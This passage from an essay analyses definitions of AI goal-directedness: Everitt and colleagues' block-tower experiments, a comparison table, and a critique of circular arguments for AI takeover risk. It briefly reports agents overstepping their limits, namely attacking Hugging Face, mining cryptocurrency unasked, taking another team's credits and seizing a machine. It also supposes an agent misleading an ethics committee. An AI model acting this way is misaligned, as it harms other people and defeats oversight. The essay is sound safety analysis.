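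Someone still has to choose what the goal may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, any fixed pattern of behaviour can get the maximum score, which is Shah's problem again. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by looking at effects on the world. For an agent that follows instructions, the goal must also depend on the instruction. Otherwise a model that debugs a program on Monday and plans a holiday on Tuesday may appear to have no consistent goal.

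An invented example shows how limits on means affect the score. A system must choose once between a forbidden shortcut that always cures a patient, a permitted treatment that works 90% of the time, and doing nothing, which never works. The system always chooses the permitted treatment. If the proposed goal is "cure the patient", the best model gives the shortcut a probability of 52% and the permitted treatment only 42%, so the system scores 0.23 out of a possible 1.10. If the goal is "cure the patient without breaking the rules", the best model predicts the system's choice perfectly, so the system scores 1.10.

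### How much of its ability a system uses

A system may do badly at a goal because it lacks ability or because it isn't trying. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by defining goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and abilities to achieve a given goal:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

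For example, suppose random choices produce a tower 15 cm high, a model builds one of 16.5 cm, and its abilities would allow 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 1.5/2, or 0.75. A weak model can score 1 if it builds the tallest tower its abilities allow.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in a simulated world of three to five blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block any number of times, but every measurement contained a random error. In other tasks, it had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disturbances and irrelevant text. The researchers first tested each skill separately, for example by asking a model only to estimate a block's height. They then simulated how well the model would do on the full task if it used each skill as well as it had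 in the separate tests.

Most models fell short. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to eliminate the shortfall. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness in this sense is a fairly stable trait.

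These experiments used one simple environment and models that are now old. The researchers also tried models trained to reason at length, but could not evaluate them systematically because they often made up the environment's responses. The agents that spent days attacking Hugging Face in 2026 do not seem to have had the same problem with effort.

Everitt and colleagues say that many ethical principles rely on partial goal-directedness. For example, it is good to make money, but not by fraud. By that reasoning, the system that cured cancer would be only partly goal-directed. But the formula gives that result only if forbidden methods count as part of the system's abilities. Suppose the system cures 60% of patients, the most it can cure with permitted methods, but could cure 80% by breaking rules. If random choices cure nobody, it scores 0.75 when forbidden methods count and 1 when they don't.

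*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines tests of behaviour with probes, which are meant to extract information about the goal from a network's internal activity. Such methods might eventually help researchers tell whether an agent avoided a shortcut because a rule forbade it or because it never noticed the shortcut, which is often unclear from behaviour alone.

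### Four systems compared

The table applies these accounts to four systems. Shah proposes no definition of his own, so his row uses the definition he shows to be empty.

| Account | Chess engine | Language model that pursues whatever goal it is given | Research agent that keeps to permitted methods | Agent that gathers resources unasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ngo: comparative advantage at taking over the world | Almost none | Depends on its strengths | Low if it is much better at science than at gaining power | High only if it is unusually good at gaining power |
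| *Two Tales of AI Takeover*: coherence and flexibility | Yes, within the game | Yes, within each task | Yes | Yes, if it steadily pursues some outcome |
| Maximising some utility function, as Shah discusses it | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grace: having goals strongly | Nearly, within the game | Not from one task to the next | Only if the goal includes the limits | Perhaps, if the resources serve a consistent goal |
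| MacDermott and colleagues: how well a goal predicts behaviour | High for winning | High if the goal takes the instruction into account | Higher if the goal includes the limits | High for gathering, if it does so consistently |
| Everitt and colleagues: use of abilities toward a given goal | High if it plays as well as it can | Below 1 for most models tested | Up to 1 if only permitted abilities count | Low if gathering distracts it from its task |

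The chess engine is goal-directed by most of these accounts, yet it isn't a threat to anyone. *contra strong coherence* quotes a comment pointing out that AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, reliably wins at Go and doesn't get distracted.

Gathering resources is not enough to make an agent goal-directed on any of the more demanding accounts. If ROME was only imitating what it had read when it mined cryptocurrency, the money may have served no goal. By Everitt and colleagues' measure, the mining would even count against ROME's goal-directedness, because it distracted from the assigned work.

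The accounts disagree most about the research agent, mainly over whether its limits are part of its goal. The answer can change predictions about the agent's behavior, though the difference might not show until the ethics committee refuses approval. An agent whose goal is "cures with the ethics committee's approval" has a reason to seek approval, and might pressure or mislead the committee to get it. An agent that wants cures but won't act without approval has less reason to pressure or mislead the committee, provided it also won't manipulate people.

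### The risk of a circular argument

People sometimes argue for danger roughly as follows:

1. An AI that reliably cures cancer must be goal-directed.
2. A goal-directed AI will use whatever means work best, including taking resources from people.
3. So an AI that reliably cures cancer will take resources from people.

The argument needs one meaning of "goal-directed" that makes both premises true. If the term means persistently steering toward an outcome, as in Soares's behaviourist sense of wanting, the first premise is nearly true by definition, but the second is doubtful. If it means being willing to use any method, the second premise is much easier to accept, but the first becomes doubtful. Christiano made a similar complaint about "want", and Grace makes it about goal-directedness. She notes that economic pressure, training and coherence arguments may each favour a different kind of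 goal-directedness, and that none of these kinds need imply a zealous drive to control the universe.

If researchers adopt a definition of goal-directedness that requires willingness to use any means, no law-abiding system could be a counterexample to the claim that goal-directed systems will use dangerous means when those work best. GLM-5.1, which took another team's credits, would count as goal-directed, and GPT-5.5, which stopped instead, would not. Saying that goal-directed systems take credits would then not help predict what the next model will do, because researchers would still not know whether that model, or one able to cure cancer, will be goal-directed in this sense.

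Ngo's account changes the question in the same way. If agency means being relatively good at taking over the world, then agentic systems are relatively good at it by definition. The open question, which Ngo asked, is how agentic the first AI to cure cancer will be.

### What difficult tasks select for

Defenders of the argument can reply that the definition only names a property, and that difficult tasks select for this property whatever it is called. Suppose a shipyard defines a strong rope as one that can hold ten tonnes. Strong ropes then hold ten tonnes by definition, but if the shipyard throws away every rope that breaks under that load, the ropes it has left will be strong because of how it chose them. In the same way, developers who keep only the systems that succeed at very hard tasks may end up with systems that will use any means.

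*Two Tales of AI Takeover* reconstructs a version of this reply from Yudkowsky's remarks. If a system reliably produces useful results, something in it must be choosing good outputs over bad ones by a consistent standard. To do useful work, this standard must depend on what will happen in the world later. And if solving problems is a search for actions whose results score well, as Yudkowsky told Ngo, the system will approximately maximise a utility function, whatever its developers intended.

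The essay accepts that a consistent standard is needed, but says it could be "do the requested task helpfully, harmlessly and honestly". The system would apply this standard every time and still take its particular goals from each request. Even if a system can be described as maximising a fixed utility function, it may not work by maximising one, which is close to Shah's point about the twitching robot.

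The reply from selection is right that a definition can be harmless if separate evidence shows that training produces what it describes. But the shipyard's test selects only for what it tests, and ropes that hold ten tonnes when dry may break when wet. Hard tasks clearly select for persistence and skill at getting around obstacles. They select for willingness to break rules only if doing so leads to more success during training and nobody penalises it. OpenAI's training did reward an agent for seizing control of a machine to change the time on a post. In Thaman's experiment, by contrast, closing the shortcuts hardly changed how often models succeeded, so selecting for success there would barely have favoured rule-breaking.

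Customers' choices also affect how goal-directed AI systems become. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who try to help the company in unforeseen ways. If systems closer to pure maximisers cause more unwanted side effects, buyers have a reason to choose less goal-directed ones. She expects buyers to avoid the most extreme systems but still choose more agency than is best for society, because some of the harm will fall on other people.
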